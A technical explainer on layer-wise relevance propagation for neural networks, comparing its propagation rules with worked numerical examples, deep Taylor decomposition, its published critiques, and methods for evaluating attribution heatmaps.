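# Whether one relevance propagation rule can serve every neural network and every kind of input data

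## Relevance propagation and its rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining single outputs of a neural network. It takes one number that the network computed for one input, such as the score for "rooster" on a photograph, and gives each pixel a share of it. The shares form a heatmap when laid over the photograph. Samek, Arras and colleagues show a heatmap for a rooster in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, with most of the score on the head and comb.

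*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers. Other researchers have since extended it to recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) summarizes this history. The overall procedure has hardly changed, but there are now many propagation rules, which are formulas for passing a layer's share of the score to that layer's inputs. Different rules can give very different heatmaps for the same network and the same photograph.

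### What an attribution is

LRP produces an attribution, which scores how much each input feature, such as a pixel, word or sensor reading, contributed to one output of a model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from interpretability, which it treats as a property of the model itself, and from causal analysis, which examines how the output would change under an outside intervention on a feature. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) also distinguishes attribution from sensitivity. The gradient of a car detector shows what would make an image more or less of a car, while an attribution should show what makes it a car.

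In a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, feature $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$, and the contributions add up to the output except for the constant $b$. A deep network has no such sum to read off. Samek and colleagues see two obstacles to replacing the whole network with its linear approximation around a reference point. First, in a function such as $f(x, y) = xy$ the inputs matter only jointly, and a linear approximation near the origin misses their joint effect. Second, the gradient of a deep network varies so erratically from one point to the next (a problem known as shattered gradients) that a single linearization yields mostly noise. LRP tries to avoid both problems by never approximating the network as a whole. Instead, it divides the relevance of each neuron among that neuron's inputs, where the function is usually just a weighted sum followed by one simple nonlinearity.

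### From the output back to the input

Take a network in which neuron $k$ computes

$$a_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

from the activations $a_j$ of the layer below. The $w_{jk}$ are weights, $b_k$ is a constant called the bias, and $\sigma$ is an activation function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero. LRP begins with an ordinary forward pass and stores every activation. It then takes the output neuron of interest and sets its relevance, the quantity that will travel backwards, equal to its score. Normally this is the score before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. An analyst who wants to know what spoke for "cat" in an image that the network labelled "dog" can start from the cat score instead.

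From there the computation runs in reverse. Neuron $k$, holding relevance $R_k$, sends a message $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ to each neuron $j$ that fed it, and each neuron $j$ adds up the messages that arrive:

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}.$$

The left-hand equation is the conservation requirement that a neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives. If this holds at every neuron, the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the scores of the input features add up to $f(x)$. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, in which the current balances at every junction and therefore between the two ends. The procedure stops when the messages reach the input, and takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network.

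Conservation is a weak requirement. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by a set of constraints rather than a specific algorithm, and noted that different algorithms could satisfy them and give different results. Their counterexample is a linear classifier whose output is divided among its terms in proportion to their absolute size. The shares add up to the output, but they all have the same sign as it, so no feature can count as evidence against the prediction, which makes no sense for most classification problems. Even with further constraints, such as requiring that an input with a larger contribution never receive a smaller share, many ways of dividing the relevance remain.

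### The formulas

Most rules are instances of one generic formula,

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_l z_{lk}}\, R_k,$$

where $z_{jk}$ stands for whatever one takes to be the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$. The rules differ in how they fill in $z_{jk}$ and in what they do to the denominator. The sums over $l$ run over all inputs of neuron $k$ and may include the bias as an extra input with the constant value 1.

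LRP-0 divides relevance in proportion to each input's signed contribution:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_l a_l w_{lk}}\, R_k.$$

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) show in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* that, in networks of ReLU and max-pooling units, the result equals gradient × input, the attribution that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input.

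When the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, the denominator of LRP-0 comes close to zero and the shares can grow without bound. LRP-ε adds a small term of matching sign, which keeps the shares finite and absorbs some relevance:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_l a_l w_{lk} + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_l a_l w_{lk}\big)}\, R_k.$$

LRP-γ, which goes back to Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, enlarges the positive weights by a factor of $1 + \gamma$ before dividing, and so tilts the result towards supporting evidence. Here and below, a raised plus or minus keeps only the positive or negative part of a number:

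$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_l a_l (w_{lk} + \gamma w_{lk}^+)}\, R_k.$$

LRP-αβ divides relevance separately over the positive and the negative contributions, and then combines the two results with weights that the user sets:

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_l (a_l w_{lk})^+} - \beta \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_l (a_l w_{lk})^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

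The z+ rule is the case $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$. It drops the negative contributions altogether:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_l (a_l w_{lk})^+}\, R_k.$$

LRP-γ approaches the same rule as γ goes to infinity, at least for the non-negative inputs that a ReLU layer supplies.

Two further rules ignore the activations. The flat rule gives each of a neuron's $n$ inputs an equal share, which blurs the heatmap to the size of the region that the neuron looks at:

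$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{1}{n}\, R_k.$$

The w² rule divides by squared weights and serves for a first layer whose inputs can be any real number:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^2}{\sum_l w_{lk}^2}\, R_k.$$

The box rule is a first-layer rule specific to pixels, which have a lowest and a highest possible value. Its derivation, like that of the w² rule, starts with the range of the layer's inputs.

### One neuron by hand

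A single ReLU neuron is enough to show how far the rules diverge. Let it have three inputs, each equal to 1, with weights of 3, −3 and 1 and no bias. The weighted sum is 1, so the neuron outputs 1. Suppose its relevance is also 1.

Under LRP-0 the denominator is 1, so each input receives its own contribution. With ε = 0.25 the denominator rises to 1.25 and every share shrinks by a fifth. With γ = 0.25 the positive weights become 3.75 and 1.25 while the negative one stays at −3, and each is divided by their sum, 2. Under LRP-αβ with α = 2, the inputs with positive weights split a relevance of 2 in the ratio three to one, and the input with the negative weight receives −1.

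| Rule | Input 1 (weight 3) | Input 2 (weight −3) | Input 3 (weight 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 1.875 | −1.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| z+ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| w² | 9/19 | 9/19 | 1/19 | 1 |
| Flat | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The column for input 2 shows how the rules differ. Under LRP-0, input 2 is strong evidence against the output, as strong as input 1 is in favour. Under z+ it is irrelevant, under the flat rule it is mildly supportive, and under the w² rule it ranks equal to input 1. Only LRP-ε fails to conserve the total, because the stabilizer absorbs the missing 0.2.

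Increasing γ moves the result gradually from LRP-0 toward z+. At γ = 1 the relevances are (1.2, −0.6, 0.4), and at γ = 10 the second input's relevance is about −0.07. Changing ε leaves the proportions among a neuron's inputs the same, so its effect is easier to see by comparing neurons. The same ε that removes 20 percent of the relevance here would remove only about 2 percent from a neuron whose contributions summed to 10. LRP-ε therefore reduces relevance most in neurons whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and has little effect where one side clearly outweighs the other.

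Papers use two sign conventions for β. The formula above, with a minus sign and $\alpha - \beta = 1$, comes from the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues, who also require β ≥ 0. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) still applies this version to biological networks. Bach and colleagues wrote a plus sign and required $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so the LRP-αβ row of the table would have β = −1 in their convention. The two versions agree once β changes sign, except that Bach and colleagues also give α = β = ½ as an example, which the condition β ≥ 0 excludes in the other convention. On the neuron above, this setting yields (0.375, 0.5, 0.125), giving the largest positive share to the only input that worked against the output.

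Another choice is whether to include the neuron's bias in the denominator. If the neuron also had a bias of 1, its output and relevance would be 2. With the bias included, LRP-0 would assign half of that relevance to the bias instead of the inputs, while z+ would assign only a fifth to it. Leaving the bias out, as the tutorial does for LRP-αβ, passes all the relevance on to the inputs.

These differences persist in a large network. Gibaru and Nyiri ran several rules on VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier with 16 weight layers, and found that total relevance matched the output to within rounding error. The heatmaps still differed in sign, in the share of the score left on biases, in how well they tracked the model's behaviour, in how much they concentrated on the object, and in how much they changed with the class being explained. A perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed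 the LRP-0 map by 1.5 percent and the other maps by 0.06 to 0.11 percent. Conservation is the only property that all these rules share, so it does very little to narrow the choice between them.

### Judging an attribution without a right answer

No one can look up which row of the table is correct, because how much a feature "contributed" depends on what its presence is compared with and on how features that act together are counted. The network's weights do not determine either choice. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that no ground-truth attribution exists. Researchers can build artificial cases with a known answer, for example by planting a telltale word in the training texts and verifying that the model relies on it. For an ordinary network on ordinary data, they have to use indirect tests. *XAI-Units* (2025) cautions that these mostly give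 a rough indication of how one method performs relative to others.

The most common way to evaluate an attribution is the perturbation test, which measures how faithful the attribution is to the model. One removes the most relevant feature, records the output, and repeats with the next most relevant until none remain. A steep early drop in the output suggests that the attribution found features the model depends on. However, removing features can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as images with black patches, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Retraining the network after each removal avoids this problem but takes a lot of computation.

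A localization test uses images in which people have drawn a box around the object. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) divide the positive relevance inside the box by all the positive relevance in the image. This ratio is easy to compute, but it is informative only to the extent that the model relies on the object. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, an accurate heatmap would highlight the water and score poorly on the test.

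Robustness tests compare the attributions of nearly identical inputs, on the principle that such inputs should receive nearly identical explanations. It is difficult to separate the explanation's robustness from the model's. According to *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), existing tests often take their similar inputs from research on adversarial attacks, so the results also reflect the model's own vulnerability to such attacks. Some ranking measures may also penalize changes in an attribution unfairly, according to the same paper.

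One can also compare an attribution with how much the output changes when each feature is removed in turn. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this change as its reference because it depends only on the function the network computes, not on how the network computes it. In a purely linear network, LRP gives exactly these scores. A single ReLU can break the agreement, as the example neuron shows. Without its ReLU, setting each input to zero in turn changes the output by 3, −3 and 1, which matches the LRP-0 row. With the ReLU, the changes are 1, −3 and 1, because removing input 1 or input 3 leaves a sum of −2 or 0, and the neuron outputs zero either way. These changes match no row of the table and do not add up to the output. Leave-one-out is thus a reference that someone has to choose, like the others. It also needs one forward pass per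 feature, which discourages using it in place of LRP on large models.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) sorts tests of explanations into six categories. Among them are randomization tests, which check whether an explanation deteriorates when the model is randomly changed, and complexity tests, which give higher scores to explanations that rely on few features. The categories measure different things, so some disagreement among them is expected. Disagreement within a single category is more troubling. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes several accepted definitions of faithfulness that rank the same pair of explanations differently.

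### Three claims about needing more than one rule

The statement that LRP needs several rules can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

The most basic claim is that some types of layer need their own rules. The formulas above assume a weighted sum, but a gate that multiplies two signals has no weights $w_{jk}$ to put into them, and neither does a softmax. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* describes how implementations of LRP commonly assign a dedicated rule to each type of layer. For example, an activation function that acts on one value at a time passes its relevance back unchanged. The claim is largely mathematical. To refute it, someone would need one formula that covers sums, products and normalizations and gives sensible results on all of them.

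A stronger claim is that a mixture of rules works better than a single rule even where the single rule could be used throughout the network. In a plain convolutional classifier, nearly every layer is a weighted sum, so LRP-0 or z+ can be applied uniformly, as early work did. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe how practitioners gradually adopted composites, which assign different rules to different layers by type or depth, because the heatmaps looked better to them. Whether composites are better is an empirical question, and the answer can be no more reliable than the quality tests behind it. Not all authors agree on which rule belongs where. Samek and colleagues recommend LRP-γ for the lower, convolutional layers of an image network, while Sarpong and Commey describe it as a rule for the upper layers.

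The strongest claim is that the best mixture changes with the model, the data and the measure of quality. Samek and colleagues offer some support for it. They report that z+ is rather unselective on typical image classifiers but worked very well on a network that answers questions about pictures, and that LRP-ε suited a text classifier. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they advise trying z+ in every hidden layer and, if an objective measure of quality is available, searching over combinations of rules. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) likewise treats the rule for each layer as a design choice that needs justification. Even conservation can depend on the architecture. Gibaru and Nyiri found that z+ conserved the output on VGG-16 but lost part of it on ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden values take both signs. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization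 and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) scores explanations of four image networks on measures of faithfulness, localization, robustness, complexity and randomization, so the preferred setting can differ between measures.

Even if composites outperform single rules, the same composite may not be best everywhere. If one is, a fixed recipe that assigns rules by layer would serve every user. It would be a universal method, though slightly more complicated than its proponents hoped. If the best composite varies, someone has to choose one for each new combination of network, data and purpose, and decide which quality test should guide the choice.

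## Deriving a rule from the range of a layer's inputs

Early users of LRP chose their rules mostly by trial, but Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) tried to derive them in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. Their method, deep Taylor decomposition, provides the main theoretical argument that the rule must depend on the data. It assigns one rule to layers whose inputs can be any real number, another to layers that receive the non-negative outputs of ReLUs, and a third to layers that receive pixels.

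The derivation starts by requiring that relevance be conserved and that no pixel receive a negative share. The second requirement amounts to assuming that the image contains no evidence against the predicted object. These requirements still allow absurd heatmaps, such as one that spreads the score evenly over all pixels or one that puts all of it on the first pixel. The derivation therefore uses a Taylor expansion to select a rule.

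### Expanding a neuron around a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus its slope there times the distance from that point. Montavon and colleagues place the reference at a root point $\tilde{x}$, where the function is zero, so that only the slope terms remain:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{x = \tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i).$$

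Each input has one term, which is its relevance. The root point is a version of the input without the evidence. One illustration shows a photograph of a building next to a copy in which only the building is blurred. A good root point removes the object and leaves the trees and sky unchanged, so it should be close to the original.

Finding the nearest root of a whole network is slow, and the search may fail because the optimization problem is not convex. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time, in four steps.

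First, write the relevance of neuron $k$ as a function of its inputs. For the output neuron this is simply its score. For neurons further down, the method assumes that relevance equals the neuron's activation times a positive factor $c_k$, which stands for everything in the layers above and is treated as a constant:

$$R_k(a) = c_k \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big).$$

Next, choose a root point $\tilde{a}$, where the weighted sum plus the bias is zero. A neuron with many inputs has infinitely many such points. One way to pick a single point is to start at the actual input and move in a direction $v$ until the sum reaches zero:

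$$\tilde{a}_j = a_j - t\,v_j, \qquad t = \frac{\sum_i a_i w_{ik} + b_k}{\sum_i v_i w_{ik}}.$$

Then expand around that point. An active ReLU neuron is linear all the way down to zero, so the expansion has no error as long as $c_k$ really is constant:

$$R_k = \sum_j c_k\, w_{jk}\, (a_j - \tilde{a}_j).$$

Finally, insert the root point and read off the shares:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{v_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i v_i w_{ik}}\, R_k.$$

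The factor $c_k$ is now included in $R_k$, and only the direction $v$ is left to choose. Choosing a propagation rule therefore means choosing a direction in which to search for a root.

### Three ranges and three rules

If the inputs can be any real number, every root is a possible input, and the nearest one is the natural choice. It lies in the direction of the neuron's weights, so $v_j = w_{jk}$. Substituting this into the last formula gives the w² rule.

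If the inputs come from ReLUs, the nearest root may have negative coordinates, which no ReLU can produce. Montavon and colleagues therefore search along a line that stays in the permitted range, from the actual input to the point where every input with a positive weight is zero and the others keep their values. Only negative contributions remain at that point, and the derivation requires biases of zero or less, so the neuron is inactive there and the line must contain a root. The direction is $v_j = a_j$ for inputs with positive weights and $v_j = 0$ for the rest, which gives the z+ rule. An input with a negative weight receives no relevance because it has the same value at the root as in the data.

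Pixels have a lowest value $l_j \le 0$ and a highest value $h_j \ge 0$. Here the line runs toward the corner of the permitted box that is least favourable to the neuron, with the lowest value for each input that has a positive weight and the highest value for each input that has a negative one. The result is the box rule:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk} - l_j w_{jk}^+ - h_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_i \big(a_i w_{ik} - l_i w_{ik}^+ - h_i w_{ik}^-\big)}\, R_k.$$

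The numerator equals $(a_j - l_j)\,w_{jk}^+ + (a_j - h_j)\,w_{jk}^-$. Neither term can be negative, so the rule meets the positivity requirement as well as conserving relevance.

Montavon and colleagues compared the w² rule and the box rule on a network with one layer of 400 hidden neurons. They trained it to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Pixel values ranged from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. Both rules conserved the output, and both produced blurred heatmaps. The w² heatmaps did not quite line up with the digits, while the box-rule heatmaps covered the digits completely and lined up well. They judged the alignment by eye, so the result only mildly supports adapting the rule to the input range.

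### A feature whose value is zero

The rules differ most visibly when a feature equals zero. For example, a neuron with no bias, inputs 0 and 1, weights 2 and 1, and pixel bounds of −1 and 1 has a weighted sum of 1 and a relevance of 1. The box rule gives both inputs a numerator of 2, calculated as $0 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 2$ for the first and $1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1$ for the second.

| Rule | Root point | Distance from the input | Share of input 1 (value 0) | Share of input 2 (value 1) |
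|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Box | (−0.25, 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| w² | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

LRP-0 multiplies each weight by the input's value, so an input of zero never receives relevance, however large its weight. The z+ rule also gives such an input no relevance. This makes sense if the input is the activation of a ReLU neuron that detects some pattern, because zero then means the pattern is absent.

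On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, however, zero is medium grey. If the first pixel had been black, the weighted sum would have been −1 and the neuron would have stayed inactive, so the pixel's greyness mattered. LRP-0 gives the pixel no relevance because it compares it with medium grey. The box rule compares it with black and gives it half the relevance. The w² rule also gives it a share, but that share depends only on the weights and is the same for every image that activates the neuron.

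The problem is clearer when the pixels are recoded. If we add 1 to every pixel, so that the scale runs from 0 to 2, and set the bias to −3 to compensate, the inputs become 1 and 2 and the neuron's output stays the same. The box rule and the w² rule still give the shares in the table, but LRP-0 now gives each input a relevance of 2 and the bias a relevance of −3. LRP-0's result depends on where the scale's designer put zero, which is a good reason to use a different rule in the first layer.

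### From one layer to a deep network

In a deep network, the argument relies on the factor $c_k$ staying constant between the actual input and the root. Montavon and colleagues offer two ways to obtain a suitable relevance function. One is to train a small auxiliary network that predicts each neuron's relevance from lower-level activations. The other needs no training but assumes that the z+ rule has already been applied to the layer above. Relevance is then the product of the neuron's activation and a positive factor, which they treat as constant because it depends only weakly on the layer's inputs.

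This shortcut requires z+ in the layer above, so every hidden layer ends up with z+, and only the first layer can use the w² or the box rule. The composite recommended in the original theory for ReLU image networks was therefore simple, with one rule for all hidden layers, one for the pixels and no parameters to tune.

Montavon and colleagues applied this composite to two large image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, but had to depart from the theory in places. The derivation forbids positive biases, which both networks have, so the researchers treated these biases as extra neurons that could receive relevance. They also skipped the normalization layers when propagating relevance backward. The heatmaps covered whole objects and looked similar for the two networks.

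Their supplement compares these heatmaps with those from LRP-αβ and LRP-ε, each with one setting throughout a network. The best setting varied. With α = 2 and β = 1, LRP worked well on CaffeNet but gave heatmaps that were too sparse on GoogLeNet and had a lot of negative relevance on the handwritten digits. The deep Taylor heatmaps changed less from one network to another, but the LRP heatmaps were sharper, put less relevance on irrelevant regions and suffered less from a grid pattern caused by the spacing of the convolution filters. The researchers could not explain this advantage and left it for future work. The comparison supports the claim that the best setting depends on the model, but it does not show that the rules derived from the input range give better explanations.

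### Fitting LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ into the scheme

LRP-0 and LRP-ε are older than deep Taylor decomposition, and LRP-γ came later. In their 2019 overview, Montavon and colleagues justified LRP as a form of deep Taylor decomposition, and Samek and colleagues describe the reference points that produce the three rules. For LRP-0, the path to the reference point runs from the input straight toward the origin, so $v_j = a_j$. The path for LRP-ε is the same but ends early, at $\delta a$ with $\delta = \varepsilon/(a_k + \varepsilon)$, where $a_k$ is the neuron's activation. LRP-γ uses $v_j = a_j(1 + \gamma)$ for inputs with positive weights and $v_j = a_j$ for the others.

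The ReLU neuron from the previous section, with three inputs of 1 and weights of 3, −3 and 1, shows where these points lie. Multiplying each weight by its input's distance from the reference point gives the same shares as in that section.

| Rule | Reference point | Neuron's output there | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1.73 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 1.39 |
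| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | (0.375, 0.5, 0.375) | 0 | 1.02 |
| z+ | (0.75, 1, 0.75) | 0 | 0.35 |
| w² | (0.84, 1.16, 0.95) | 0 | 0.23 |

The neuron still outputs 0.2 at the reference point of LRP-ε, so that point is not quite a root. The stabilizer absorbed exactly this amount of relevance.

Samek and colleagues use the distances to explain why the rules behave differently. The root of LRP-0 is far from the data, so the comparison can bring in irrelevant factors, and they would reserve this rule for simple functions such as the top layers of a network. LRP-ε and LRP-γ use closer points, which in their view puts the explanation in better context. But distance cannot be the only criterion. The w² rule is derived by minimizing the distance, so its root is the closest of all, yet it divides relevance without using the activations.

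Samek and colleagues classify the flat rule and LRP-αβ, except in its z+ case, as outside the theory. With α = 2 and β = 1, the neuron above still has a matching root with positive coordinates, at about (0.5, 0.67, 0.5). If the negative weight were −1 instead of −3, the first coordinate would have to be −0.5, which no ReLU can produce.

A tutorial from TU Berlin implements LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ with one version of the generic formula from the previous section. They are still separate rules, because someone has to choose ε and the change to the weights for each layer.

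The extension also weakened the link between the rule and the input range. In 2015, z+ was the recommended rule for every hidden ReLU layer. By 2019, the theory covered LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ in the same kind of layer, although the range of the layer's inputs had not changed.

### How much the range decides

All five reference points in the last table have non-negative coordinates, so every one of them is a possible set of ReLU outputs. The range cannot choose among these rules for that neuron. A small calculation shows how much freedom there is. Take any set of shares $R_j$ that add up to the neuron's output, and let $c_k = 1$. If no weight is zero, the point with coordinates

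$$\tilde{a}_j = a_j - \frac{R_j}{w_{jk}}$$

is a root, and expanding around it returns exactly the shares one started with. Any conservative division of relevance at a neuron therefore corresponds to some root point.

The range does exclude some of these divisions. If the inputs cannot be negative, an input with a positive weight cannot receive more than its own contribution $a_j w_{jk}$, because its root value would then be negative. Sometimes only one division remains. In the two-input example, if both inputs came from ReLUs, the origin would be the only admissible root and the shares would have to be (0, 1). For the same reason, a layer that adds up ReLU outputs must divide relevance in proportion to the activations.

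With pixel bounds of −1 and 1, the same neuron's admissible roots form a line and yield every split from (−1, 2) to (1, 0). Requiring positive shares narrows this to the splits between (0, 1) and (1, 0), which still include LRP-0, the box rule and the w² rule. The box rule gives an even split because it searches toward the least favourable corner. Montavon and colleagues restricted the search to a line toward that corner because finding the nearest root inside a bounded range can be difficult, and they acknowledge that the root they find is not the nearest. Their supplement also notes that the path of LRP-0 toward the origin stays within all three input ranges. The positivity requirement, rather than the input range, rules out LRP-0 when some contributions are negative.

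Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, similarly conclude that "no principled way to pick the roots and rules exists." They contrast the method with Shapley values, which are the only way to divide a joint payoff among players that satisfies a particular set of four axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable uniqueness result.

Sixt and Landgraf's proofs concern the full recursive procedure, in which each layer's relevance function includes the expansions of all the layers above. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, within which its slope is constant. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer cannot make the region where the root may lie larger than the linear region of the network from that layer upwards. Such regions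 can be tiny in a deep network, which weakens part of the method's motivation. Requiring non-positive biases does not help. If every bias is −1, the output at the origin is zero, but so is the slope, so the origin belongs to a different region from any input that activates the network.

Their next result concerns root points that stay fixed when the layer's input changes slightly. In that case the entire recursion collapses to

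$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. If the root is the origin and has no relevance itself, this is gradient × input. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues had obtained the same formula for a whole ReLU network without biases by placing the root very close to the origin. The proof by Sixt and Landgraf shows that going through the layers one at a time adds nothing when the roots are fixed. The method was supposed to be more stable than the gradient, and with fixed roots it simply returns the gradient in another form.

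The roots of the z+, w² and LRP-γ rules change with the layer's input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that, for such roots, the relevance passed further down also depends on the derivative of the root point with respect to that input. Nothing in the theory restricts this derivative, and they conclude that a suitable choice of root points could justify any explanation. This is a serious objection to using the theory as proof that a heatmap is correct. It has less force against a particular rule such as z+, which leaves no freedom once someone has adopted it, but the theory doesn't explain why anyone should adopt that rule over another.

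Practical implementations avoid the full recursion by treating $c_k$ as constant, an assumption that is also disputed. Moving one neuron's inputs to its root can switch other neurons in the same layer on or off, which changes the relevance arriving from above. Samek and colleagues, three of whom helped develop the original theory, argue that $c_k$ depends on the activations only through two nested sums, which reduce the effect of any single activation. For LRP-0 without biases, the sums cancel and $c_k$ is exactly constant within a linear region. For LRP-γ, the argument makes the approximation plausible but does not bound the error.

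Sixt and Landgraf tested whether each root lies in the same region as its input. They used an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and non-positive biases, and compared the network's slope at 1,000 random inputs with its slope at the corresponding roots. For each of LRP-0, LRP-γ, w² and z+, the slope at some roots differed from the slope at the input, so those roots lay in another region. Some roots produced the same network output as the input, so they had removed none of the evidence.

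The test's numbers are hard to interpret because the published pseudocode makes the step from the input to the root proportional to the neuron's relevance, whereas the derivation requires a step proportional to its activation. The two steps differ whenever $c_k$ is not 1, so some of the misplaced roots may come from the implementation. The same difference may explain why Sixt and Landgraf state that LRP-γ roots can have negative coordinates while Samek and colleagues state that they are positive. With the derivation's step, the coordinates cannot be negative if the inputs are non-negative and the biases are non-positive. The underlying objection remains, because the method does not force a root to stay in the correct linear region.

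### Replies and later use

An earlier exchange was about what the z+ rule does in practice. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found in *When Explanations Lie* that heatmaps from deep Taylor decomposition, LRP and several related methods did not depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. Arras, Osman and Samek replied in 2022 that the problem might become dominant only in extremely deep networks. They had obtained good results with z+ on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, where the heatmaps highlighted the objects the questions were about.

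Sixt and Landgraf repeated that setup with a network that answered 93.47 percent of the questions correctly. They compared 1,000 z+ heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" instead of "sphere". The heatmaps did not visibly change with the answer, but they did change when the researchers asked a different question about the same picture. Sixt and Landgraf attribute this to the architecture, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers. The good results on this network, which also underlie Samek and colleagues' favourable report on z+, therefore show that the rule can find the object in question, but not that it can explain why the network chose one answer over another. This limitation could not have been predicted from the derivation based on the input range, since z+ meets all of its requirements.

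Researchers have continued to build on the theory since the critique. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) presents choosing root points by input range as the standard approach, and *AttnLRP* (2024) extends the framework to transformers.

Deep Taylor decomposition allows several rules in most layers and determines a single rule only in special cases, such as a layer with no biases, non-negative inputs and only positive weights. Its guidance is best supported for the first layer, where the meaning of zero depends on the data's encoding and a rule that uses the input bounds avoids an arbitrary reference. In hidden ReLU layers, LRP-0, LRP-γ and z+ all have admissible root points, so the choice among them has to be based on their performance in experiments.

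## One rule or several in deep image networks

Plain image classifiers are useful for comparing LRP-0, LRP-γ and z+ in practice. VGG-16, for example, has thirteen convolutional layers and three dense layers, in which every neuron takes input from all the neurons in the layer below. A convolution is also a weighted sum, with the same small set of weights applied at every position of the image, so any of these rules can be used throughout the network. If a mixture of rules still works better, each single rule must work poorly in some of the layers.

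### LRP-0 in every layer

When LRP-0 runs through a whole ReLU network, the result is exactly gradient × input. The proof is an induction that starts at the output and works down. The claim is that every neuron $j$, in every layer, receives

$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

At the output, the activation is the score $f$ itself and its derivative with respect to itself is 1, so the formula gives $R = f$, which is where LRP starts. Now suppose the claim holds for all neurons $k$ in some layer, and let $z_k$ be the neuron's weighted sum including its bias. If neuron $k$ is active, then $a_k = z_k$, and dividing its relevance by the denominator of LRP-0 leaves only the derivative:

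$$\frac{R_k}{z_k} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k}.$$

If neuron $k$ is inactive, its activation is zero, so its relevance is zero too and it passes nothing on. A neuron $j$ in the layer below therefore receives

$$R_j = a_j \sum_{k:\, z_k > 0} w_{jk} \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

The last step applies the chain rule, using the fact that a ReLU has a slope of 1 when active and 0 when inactive. This proves the claim one layer further down, and repeating the argument layer by layer extends it to the pixels. The proof also holds for networks with max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window, as long as all the relevance goes to that value. It fails if the denominators omit the biases.

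LRP-ε with a very small ε behaves almost identically to LRP-0. Kohlbrenner and colleagues left it out of their results table because the two rules' scores matched.

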